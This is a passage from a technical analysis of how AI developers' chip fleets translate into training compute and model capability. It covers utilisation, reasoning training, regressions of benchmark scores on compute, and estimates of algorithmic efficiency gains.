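OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 was 1.74 million H100e. Suppose it runs for a year at 30% utilisation, with half of the chip time for R&D and a tenth of that half for final runs. The share is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. At the H100's 16-bit speed, this gives:

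1.74 million × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.30 × 31.5 million × 0.05 ≈ 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 39 times the training compute of GPT-4, for all the final runs of the year together. If the whole fleet trained one model for the whole year, the share would be 1 and the result twenty times larger:

| Use of 1.74 million H100e for a year | FLOP at 16-bit speed | FLOP at 8-bit speed | Multiple of GPT-4, at 16-bit speed |
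|---|---|---|---|
| One model on the whole fleet | 1.6 × 10^28 | 3.3 × 10^28 | 775 |
| All R&D | 8.1 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 388 |
| Final runs only | 8.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 39 |

Assuming that a developer trains with 8-bit numbers rather than 16-bit numbers doubles the estimate. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Epoch AI defines the H100e by 8-bit speed, but of the MiniMax and Z.ai models that Denain and Wu examined, only MiniMax-M2 was known to use 8-bit training. An analyst who multiplies a count of H100e by the 8-bit speed may therefore estimate twice as much training as the developer could do.

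For OpenAI, utilisation and the share of compute used for final runs together add more uncertainty than the chip count does. With 15% utilisation and OpenAI's 9.6% share, the year's final runs come to 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. With 35% utilisation and MiniMax's 22.6% share, they come to 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, more than five times as much. By comparison, the upper end of the interval for OpenAI's chip count is less than twice the lower end.

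The date of the count matters too. OpenAI's fleet reached 1.74 million H100e only at the end of 2025. If it grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 at the start of the year, it averaged about 900,000, and the same assumptions give about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP for that year's final runs. When a fleet is growing fast, a year-end count is too high for estimating the past year's training and too low for estimating what the developer can train in the next year.

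No developer is likely to come near the ceiling of 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. To do so, it would have to stop serving customers and running experiments for a year, and train one model across many sites and several generations of chips. The largest single campuses at the end of 2025 had about 500,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. One such campus, running for four months at 30% utilisation, could perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is less than a tenth of the ceiling, but almost twice the estimate for a whole year of final runs. A developer could therefore train a much larger model than we would expect from its past habits, without any new chips.

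### What a smaller fleet can match

Because final training runs take up so little of a large fleet, a developer with far fewer chips can match them by concentrating its chips on one run. A developer needs only one successful run to have a model trained with GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and that run takes about 9,100 H100s running for three months at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI notes that a lab with 1 million H100e could do dozens of training runs on this scale at once.

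A developer with 174,000 H100e would have a tenth of OpenAI's fleet. If it used every chip for training, it could perform 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP in six months, as much as the larger developer's final runs in a year. Using every chip for experiments in the other six months would give it the equivalent of 87,000 H100e for a full year. The larger developer would have 783,000 H100e for experiments all year, nine times as many, while also using half its fleet to serve customers.

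A developer with ten times as many chips as a rival may not train a larger model, but it can almost certainly test more ideas. Whether model size or the number of ideas tested matters more depends partly on how much the smaller developer can learn from the leader's results. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who already knows what works could replicate a leading model for a fraction of the original cost.

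Concentrating chips on one model is also risky. The smaller developer in this example puts half a year's compute into one model after few experiments. If the run fails or the design is poor, the developer can't try again at that scale until the following year. The larger developer could repeat a run of the same size by moving about 10% of its R&D compute from experiments.

Chip counts are therefore better at ruling out a training run than at ranking developers. If an actor's entire fleet could not perform 10^27 FLOP in a year, the actor did not train a model with that much compute on its own chips within a year. But the count alone does not show that a training run took place, even if the fleet could have completed it several times over.

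### How reasoning changes the calculation

For several years, pre-training made up nearly all of a model's training compute. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind put its share at 90% to 99% when the European Union drafted its AI Act, which uses training compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Around September 2024, developers began using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

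OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while its reasoning model o1 scored 77% at its high-effort setting. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Under the scaling law for pre-training, 10% more pre-training compute would hardly have changed GPT-4o's scores.

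Not all of the improvement came from training, because o1 also used more compute for each answer. A reasoning model can often do better on a problem by using more inference compute, so the same trained model can have several levels of capability. Tools such as web search and code execution can raise its performance further, and neither they nor the extra inference change the model's training compute.

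Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while further training stays at $2 million. An analyst who compared only the training costs would expect the cheaper model to be far weaker, even though the two perform equally. Epoch AI based its estimate on limited data, and the reduction varies between benchmarks.

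Reinforcement learning also complicates the step from chips to FLOP. The model spends much of this stage generating answers, and this inference leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, so the figure is uncertain. If a final run spends half of its chip time on pre-training at 30% utilisation and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, the average is 20%. The run then performs a third fewer FLOP than an analyst would expect from 30%, though it may produce a better model.

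Training compute totals omit some of the computation behind a model. Epoch AI counts pre-training and later training but excludes the generation of artificial data. For phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on an unusually large amount of such data, generating it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. The usual totals also leave out the training of separate models that judge answers during reinforcement learning.

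Training compute may become more informative again as reinforcement learning uses more of it. Epoch AI and its coauthors estimated that the compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, reasoning training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training in six to ten months. From then on, tripling the compute for reinforcement learning would roughly double the compute for the whole run, so the size of a developer's chip fleet would start to limit its training again.

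A developer with few chips can get a high benchmark score by letting its model reason for a long time at inference on a few hundred questions, but it can't offer that much reasoning to a billion users. Two developers can therefore score equally on a capability index when only one has enough chips to provide that capability on a large scale.

### When a newer model used less compute

OpenAI's models show that more chips don't always lead to larger training runs. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend.

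GPT-4.5 seems to have disappointed OpenAI. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI then got better returns from reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Applying the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, data and time, when competitors were pressuring OpenAI to release something better.

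OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during 2025, and its projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5, including experiments. An analyst who followed OpenAI's chips would have correctly predicted a better model but been wrong about how OpenAI would produce it.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over the same period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform its competitors.

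Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, because the easy gains from reinforcement learning would run out while OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing. Predictions like this are hard to check because, in May 2026, Epoch AI still had only limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. Other developers may therefore also have trained a new model with less compute than its predecessor without outsiders noticing.

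## Predicting capability from training compute

After estimating a model's training compute, an analyst has to predict how capable the model is. The scaling law described at the start applies to models that one developer trains in the same way, but rival developers use different data and methods. Analysts therefore usually compare many released models and measure how closely their scores follow their compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most detailed such study so far, covering 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

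### A regression on 809 models

The study uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. It estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the pieces of words in the training text). It then fits this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + slope × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

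The left side is the log-odds of the score. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. Log-odds suit test scores because each extra point is harder to gain near 100%.

The period effect captures progress that all developers share, such as published methods. The study divides its two and a half years into three periods and measures progress relative to the first. The developer effect captures how much better a company's models score than small developers' models trained with the same compute at the same time. The remainder is whatever makes a particular model score better or worse than the other terms predict.

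The slope is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Suppose a model scores 60%, which is a log-odds of 0.41. A model with a tenth of the compute and the same methods should have log-odds of 0.41 − 0.79 = −0.38, or a score of about 41%. The slope has a standard error of 0.19, so the predicted score could plausibly be from 32% to 50%.

### Expressing efficiency as compute

Mertens and colleagues convert each effect into the amount of extra compute that would have raised the score equally:

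M = 10^(effect / slope)

For example, the period effect for the last period is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so developers in late 2024 and early 2025 needed about 7.5 times less compute for a given score than developers in late 2022 and 2023. Oddly, the factor for the middle period is slightly higher, at 7.8, so the regression shows no shared progress between the middle and last periods.

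The factors for the ten named developers run from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Nvidia, but the ones that matter most for frontier competition are very uncertain. Treating the slope as exact, the standard errors imply these ranges:

| Developer | Compute factor, relative to small developers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |
| Google | 6.2 | 2–19 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 0.2–380 |
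| OpenAI | 10.5 | 0.2–550 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 13.4 | 0.2–950 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37–99 |

The study is therefore good evidence that some developers use compute more efficiently than others, but it can't show whether OpenAI is more efficient than Anthropic. Microsoft's high factor comes largely from small models.

Models from the same developer also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. After the regression accounts for compute, period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute than a model at the 90th percentile to reach the same capability.

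### How often the model with less compute wins

The 41-fold spread lets us estimate how often a model will beat a rival trained with more compute. This estimate assumes that efficiency follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, that the two models' remainders are independent, and that their developers are equally efficient on average.

A factor of 41 is 1.61 powers of ten. In a normal distribution, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is 0.63 powers of ten. Two models each deviate from the prediction, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.63 × √2, or 0.89. The model with less compute wins if its efficiency advantage is larger than the compute gap:

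chance of a reversal = Φ(−log10(gap) / 0.89)

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. For a threefold gap, log10(3) is 0.48 and the chance is about 30%. It falls to 13% for a tenfold gap and 1% for a hundredfold gap.

If an analyst knows that the developer with less compute is more efficient, the gap can be divided by the efficiency ratio. If that developer is five times as efficient, a tenfold gap becomes twofold, and the chance of a reversal rises from 13% to 37%. More often, the analyst doesn't know which developer is more efficient. In that case, adding the spread of the ten developer effects to the calculation raises the chances of a reversal to about 33%, 18% and 4%.

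### Growth over the years and gaps between rivals

The study's best-known result is that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This result rests on two models, the best scorers of the first and last periods. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of about 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues break this rise down as follows:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
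|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Difference between developers | +0.3 |
| Difference between the individual models | −1.3 |

On these figures, compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. GPT-4.5 was less efficient than other OpenAI models, which cancelled part of the gain.

The percentages come from a related calculation of how much compute contributes to each model's score. Compute's share rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. The study's coefficients reproduce both shares if compute is measured from a baseline of about 10^18 FLOP, a tiny training run. The shares therefore mostly reflect why a leading model outperforms a tiny one, and they do not mean that compute explains 80% to 90% of the difference between two leading models.

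Compute explains much less of the variation across all 809 models. Mertens and colleagues calculate each factor's share by averaging how much explained variation it adds over every order in which the factors could enter the regression. Compute explains 32% of the variation in the full sample and 45% among the major developers. Features of individual models that the regression can't explain account for 47% and 36%, respectively. The sample covers a very wide range of compute, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th, so compute should explain even less of the variation among rivals with similar amounts of it.

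The same slope can therefore give strong predictions over several years and weak ones between competitors. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compute rose about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 powers of ten, by the study's estimates. That is more than four times the standard deviation of the efficiency difference between two models (0.89 powers of ten), so an analyst can be confident that a model with that much more compute than an older one will be better. A threefold gap between competitors is only 0.48 powers of ten, about half that standard deviation, which gives an analyst little basis for ranking two companies' latest models.

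### Errors in the compute figures

The frontier result depends on compute estimates that look far too high. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses estimates for large closed models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The middle of Epoch AI's estimates for the run's chips and duration gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation, or 20 times less. With this lower estimate and the same slope, more compute would explain about 1.9 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds, or three-quarters.

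The comparison also starts from Llama 2 70B, which was not at the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4, released four months earlier, used about 26 times as much training compute by Epoch AI's estimate. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, training compute grew only about tenfold by the lower estimate.

Because the closed-model figures were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The best remaining model, DeepSeek V3, scored 73.2%. That is 1.8 log-odds above Llama 2 70B, although the study's appendix gives the difference as 2.5. In this second analysis, more compute accounts for 1.5 log-odds of the rise, which seems to confirm the original result.

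However, the study's estimate of DeepSeek V3's training compute is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, while Epoch AI's is 3.4 × 10^24, which Epoch rates as confident. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Calculating compute from all 671 billion overstates it about 18-fold, which matches the discrepancy. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute explains only about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise. The same mistake probably makes DeepSeek look less efficient in the table of developers than it really is.

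Correcting these figures would also change the slope, so the recalculated shares are rough, but they still make the 80% to 90% range hard to rely on. Compute was probably the largest contributor to GPT-4.5's improvement over Llama 2 70B, but most of the leading open model's improvement came from something other than compute.

### How wide the spread is for leading models

The chance of a reversal depends on the 41-fold spread in efficiency, which may not apply to flagship models, the ones analysts most want to compare. The spread covers all the models from the ten major developers in the sample, including small and specialised ones. Flagships may differ less in efficiency because companies take more care over them and usually release only the successful ones. If their spread were half as wide on a logarithmic scale, it would be about 6.4-fold.

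Another finding suggests a wider spread. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller models but only 0.47 for the larger ones. At a slope of 0.47, a tenfold cut in compute lowers a score of 60% to 48% rather than 41%. Efficiency differences then matter more relative to compute, and the log-odds difference behind the 41-fold spread would correspond to a spread of about 530-fold. Errors in the compute estimates may explain part of the drop in slope, because random errors in an explanatory variable flatten a regression's slope.

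The results also depend on the benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, compute was still the largest contributor at the frontier, accounting for 73% to 75%. But the spread between individual models grew to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers trained specifically for mathematics.

The chance of a reversal under each assumption, for equally efficient developers, is:

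| Spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles | Threefold gap | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4-fold: flagships vary half as much | 14% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 41-fold: MMLU-Pro, main result | 30% | 13% | 1% |
| 186-fold: MATH Level 5 | 35% | 21% | 6% |
| 530-fold: slope of 0.47 for large models | 38% | 25% | 9% |

The main result is a reasonable middle estimate, since the possible errors go in both directions. The assumptions matter most for a tenfold gap in training compute, where the chance that the model trained with less compute is more capable could be anywhere from 1% to 25%. A threefold gap is weak evidence of which model is more capable, unless flagship models are much more alike than other models.

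A single benchmark is a reasonable stand-in for general capability over long periods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* finds a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and Epoch's capability index, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. The correlations are high partly because the models differ so much in age and compute, and because the index includes the benchmarks. Among models of similar age and compute, a single benchmark is a less reliable guide to overall capability.

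### Regressions on capability indices

Studies that use a capability index do not rely on a single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a straight line between the capability score and the logarithm of training compute, both within three families of Llama models and across all models with known compute. Meta trained the models in each family at different sizes with the same methods. The slope is 0.22 across all models, compared with 0.168 within the families.

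The difference arises because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The slope across models of all ages therefore includes some of the gains from better methods. The slope within a family is better for comparing two rivals with equally good methods, but it is based on only twelve models, and the slopes for individual families range from 0.12 to 0.20.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, needed the same relation to study whether AI could speed up its own development. From Epoch AI's work, they derive a gain of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. That is 15 points for a tenfold increase. The slopes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* convert to the same scale through the two models that fix it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5:

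| Estimate | Index points for ten times the compute | Time for the frontier to gain as much, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Within Llama families | 9 | 8 months |
| Across all models with known compute | 12 | 10 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 15 | 13 months |

A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods should therefore be about 8 to 13 months behind. With a third of the compute, it should be about 4 to 6 months behind. These are averages, and individual models vary around them.

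Cunningham and colleagues describe the relation between training compute and capability as close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude of compute, but note that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. They also assume that better methods help equally at every scale, though some evidence suggests that methods improve faster for very large training runs. If so, a developer with little compute would have smaller runs and also gain less from each new idea.

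### Predicting the best attainable score

The highest score a model could plausibly reach with a given amount of training compute is easier to predict than its actual score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each of six benchmarks, the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at a given level of pre-training compute. It uses about 5,000 existing test results and more than 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the estimated score is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5.

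The ceiling was fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models scoring above the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. Larger models often scored below smaller ones before further training, but afterward the best attainable score rose much more consistently with compute.

The best attainable score changed most in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Small models can apparently learn to solve these mathematics problems, while large models still have an advantage on a test that depends on broad knowledge. A chip count should therefore predict how much a model knows better than it predicts how well the model does competition mathematics.

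Even for the ceiling, predictions based on compute had an average error on models from the following period only about 21% lower than predictions that gave every model the same ceiling. The periods were about three months long, and most of the models were far from the frontier. This is consistent with the 809-model study, where compute was much less informative about models of similar age than about progress over years.

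The ceiling also describes only what developers have achieved so far, and a new training method could raise it without any increase in compute.

### Whether a lead in compute will keep its value

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that compute leads will matter less and less. In their model, returns to compute diminish so strongly that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability. Thompson also coauthored the 809-model study, which concludes that developers without superior access to compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier.

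The disagreement depends on how errors in predicting text translate into capability. Under the scaling law, with α at 0.15 as in the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of another's compute always has 41% more removable error. But if both multiply their compute by 100, both errors halve, and so does the absolute difference between them. If capability depends on that absolute difference, the leader's advantage gradually disappears. If, instead, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, as it has on Epoch AI's index, a tenfold compute lead always produces the same gap in points.

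The evidence so far favours a lasting advantage, though not decisively. Mertens and colleagues find a lower slope for large models, which is consistent with diminishing returns, but Zhang and colleagues find that the advantage of larger models grew over time on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. Neither study can show what happens at levels of compute that nobody has used yet.

Reasoning models are a more immediate problem for these predictions. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them because they lacked data on the compute such models use to answer. When they included the ten, compute was still the largest contributor at the frontier, but its share was smaller. Yet every model that advanced the frontier in the year after October 2024 was a reasoning model, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The main result from Mertens and colleagues therefore leaves out the type of model whose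 capability analysts now most need to predict.

Reasoning training can raise scores far more than its compute would suggest, as it did with OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%, or 3.1 in log-odds, after reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The slope from the 809-model study predicts a rise of only 0.06 in log-odds from 20% more compute. The two tests differ, but that can't explain a gap this large.

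Reasoning also helps explain why some models score no higher than models trained with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 88 times the compute of DeepSeek-R1. At 9 to 15 index points per tenfold increase in compute, Grok 3 would be expected to score 18 to 29 points higher. It scored 138.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3, effectively a tie. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length before answering, while the tested version of Grok 3 did not.

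GPT-5 and Grok 4 are both reasoning models. GPT-5 scored higher (150.0 against 147.4), although Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute. The formula for reversals gives about a 16% chance that the model with less compute would score higher, so the result is not especially surprising.

The relation between compute and capability also needs frequent updating. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score, and finds that this amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages across capability levels. Estimates for individual levels vary from twofold to about 30,000-fold, and critics have questioned the method for this reason. The estimates are also not directly comparable with the 7.5-fold shared progress in the 809-model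 study, because the most efficient model at each level also benefits from its developer's own methods. But even with a 16-fold annual drop, an analyst using a year-old relation could wrongly conclude that an actor had too little compute to train a particular model.

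## Correcting for algorithms, data and talent

The relation between compute and capability keeps changing because developers find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. To compare two actors, an analyst needs to know how efficiently each one uses its compute, but most published figures describe how fast the field as a whole is improving.

### What an efficiency gain is

An efficiency gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, since either can reduce the compute needed.

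Mixture-of-experts models are a good example. An ordinary ("dense") language model uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Training compute depends on how many parameters each token uses, so the model can have far more parameters in total without needing more compute.

At the Chinese company Ant Group, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained one model of each kind on the same trillion tokens. The dense model had 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion but used only 0.85 billion for each token. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, the training compute was roughly:

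Dense: 6 × 6.1 × 10^9 × 10^12 ≈ 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP

Mixture of experts: 6 × 0.85 × 10^9 × 10^12 ≈ 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The mixture-of-experts model performed slightly better with about a seventh of the compute, so the gain in compute efficiency was at least 7×. The model did not save memory, because the chips still had to hold all 17.5 billion parameters.

Other designs gain less. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier DeepSeek model that used 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token and performed like a dense model with 7 billion, a gain of about 2.5×. They conclude from more than 300 training runs that the gain rises when each token uses a smaller share of the experts and when the developer has more compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers a theory in which adding experts often improves performance by a constant factor, without making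 it rise faster with compute. If the gain does grow with compute, it widens the lead of whoever has the most chips.

### How fast efficiency improves

The most often repeated estimate of algorithmic progress is 3× a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates 2× to 6× a year, and puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5× a year. By these figures, better methods and more compute have contributed similar amounts.

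Some studies measure narrower kinds of progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the falling price of running open models at a fixed level of performance and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses a public contest in which entrants train a small model to a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools one estimate for inference with three for training.

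| Source | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | – | Small models, with data and model size fixed |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | Four pooled estimates |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pre-training |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 1.5–6.8× | Inference |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1–50× | Mostly pre-training, leading models |
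| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | All training, including reasoning |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 16–60× | – | Least compute to reach a given score |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some of the 3× estimates concern training and others inference, so their similarity is no reason to trust any of them. A developer can cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of three without reducing the compute needed to train it.

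The lower estimates also omit much of the recent progress. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later stages of training. Public data on the compute used in those stages is too scarce to support a reliable trend. Epoch AI's 10× estimate is meant to include those stages, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

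The statistics add more uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first estimates how much scores would have risen in a year with compute held constant, and then converts that rise into compute:

yearly gain = exp(rise in score at fixed compute / slope)

With a rise of 0.297 and the three Llama families' average slope of 0.168, the gain is about 6×. But the slope for Llama 2 alone gives about 4×, and the slope for Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20×. With a flatter slope, extra compute explains less of the observed improvement, so more of it is attributed to better methods.

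The choice of starting models matters just as much. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objects that its result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When later models reach the same scores with far less compute, much of the apparent progress is just the difference in efficiency between developers. The high rate still helps estimate how soon others could match a particular inefficient model, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best methods improve.

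Differences between developers can also distort the average rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports that the economist Parker Whitfill argues this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress could be as much as nine times slower.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

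All these rates rest on the assumption that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations gave a gain of less than 2×. The individual gains multiply to 21.7×, but the innovations together gave only 7.9×.

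Gundlach and colleagues then compared how two types of network improve with more compute. The Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, replaced the older LSTM after 2017. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that this advantage was 352× for the typical compute budgets of 2023.

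A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a further 3.7× at that scale, and the other improvements counted added 2.6×. Multiplied by the Transformer's gain, these make a total of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the Transformer and the better balance, both of which help more as compute grows. At 10^16 FLOP, progress over the whole period could have been as little as 20×.

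The extrapolation is very long, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. An earlier version of the paper put the total gain at 6,930×, about twice the current estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for changes in how steeply performance improves with scale and found them negligible. Gundlach's later analysis of the training contest found similar gains for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The contest's improvements were mostly small refinements, though, so the finding is compatible with gains that depend on scale for a few large innovations but not for many minor ones.

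In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose A is 10 and two developers have T values of 10 and 100. Their capabilities are then 100 and 1,000. If a discovery freely available to both raises A to 100, the smaller developer's capability stays at 100 while the larger one's rises to 10,000, so the gap between them grows from tenfold to hundredfold.

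Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the evidence. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to train ever larger models. If so, developers who expect to stay short of compute might instead find methods that work well at smaller scales.

An analyst should avoid counting these effects twice. Modern models already use the Transformer, so a relation between compute and capability fitted to them already includes that architecture's advantage at scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how much measured efficiency growth depends on the baseline. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, efficiency would rise by 63% a year measured against LSTMs, but not at all measured against dense Transformers. A further penalty for the developer with less compute makes sense only for new methods that the fitted models did not use.

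### Why data is hard to separate from algorithms

A developer can reduce the compute it needs to reach a given capability by filtering out poor text, writing better practice problems or changing the network. Outsiders see only the finished model, so they can't easily tell which of these changes helped. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the improvement comes from data. Even reinforcement learning, which looks like an algorithmic advance, began to work partly because better data had produced base models that could already solve some problems and so had successes to learn from.

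Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of training recipe and data experimentally. They trained small models on different combinations of published recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by 12.0×, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it by 3.7×.

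When Patel and Han changed data and algorithms together, the gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give about 44×. Analysts therefore can't estimate a developer's efficiency by multiplying the benefit of its data by the benefit of its algorithms.

The experiment probably overstates how much data matters at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, and the test questions were fairly easy. Many improvements to training recipes also keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

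Some improvements belong to both categories. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on perhaps 100 billion tokens, counting many passes over the same text. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later matched the largest version of GPT-2 on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens of better text. Gundlach notes that part of the saving came from avoiding repeated passes and from choosing an amount of data better suited to the model's size. He attributes only a 2× to 4× gain to the quality of the text itself.

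Access to data matters more when comparing developers. Anyone can use public text collections, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Developers with large chip budgets usually have large data budgets too, so accounting for private data will often increase their lead.

### Who benefits more

A correction for efficiency changes a ranking only if it helps one developer more than another. If two developers' training compute differs by some factor, the gap in effective compute is:

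effective gap = compute gap × (leader's efficiency / follower's efficiency)

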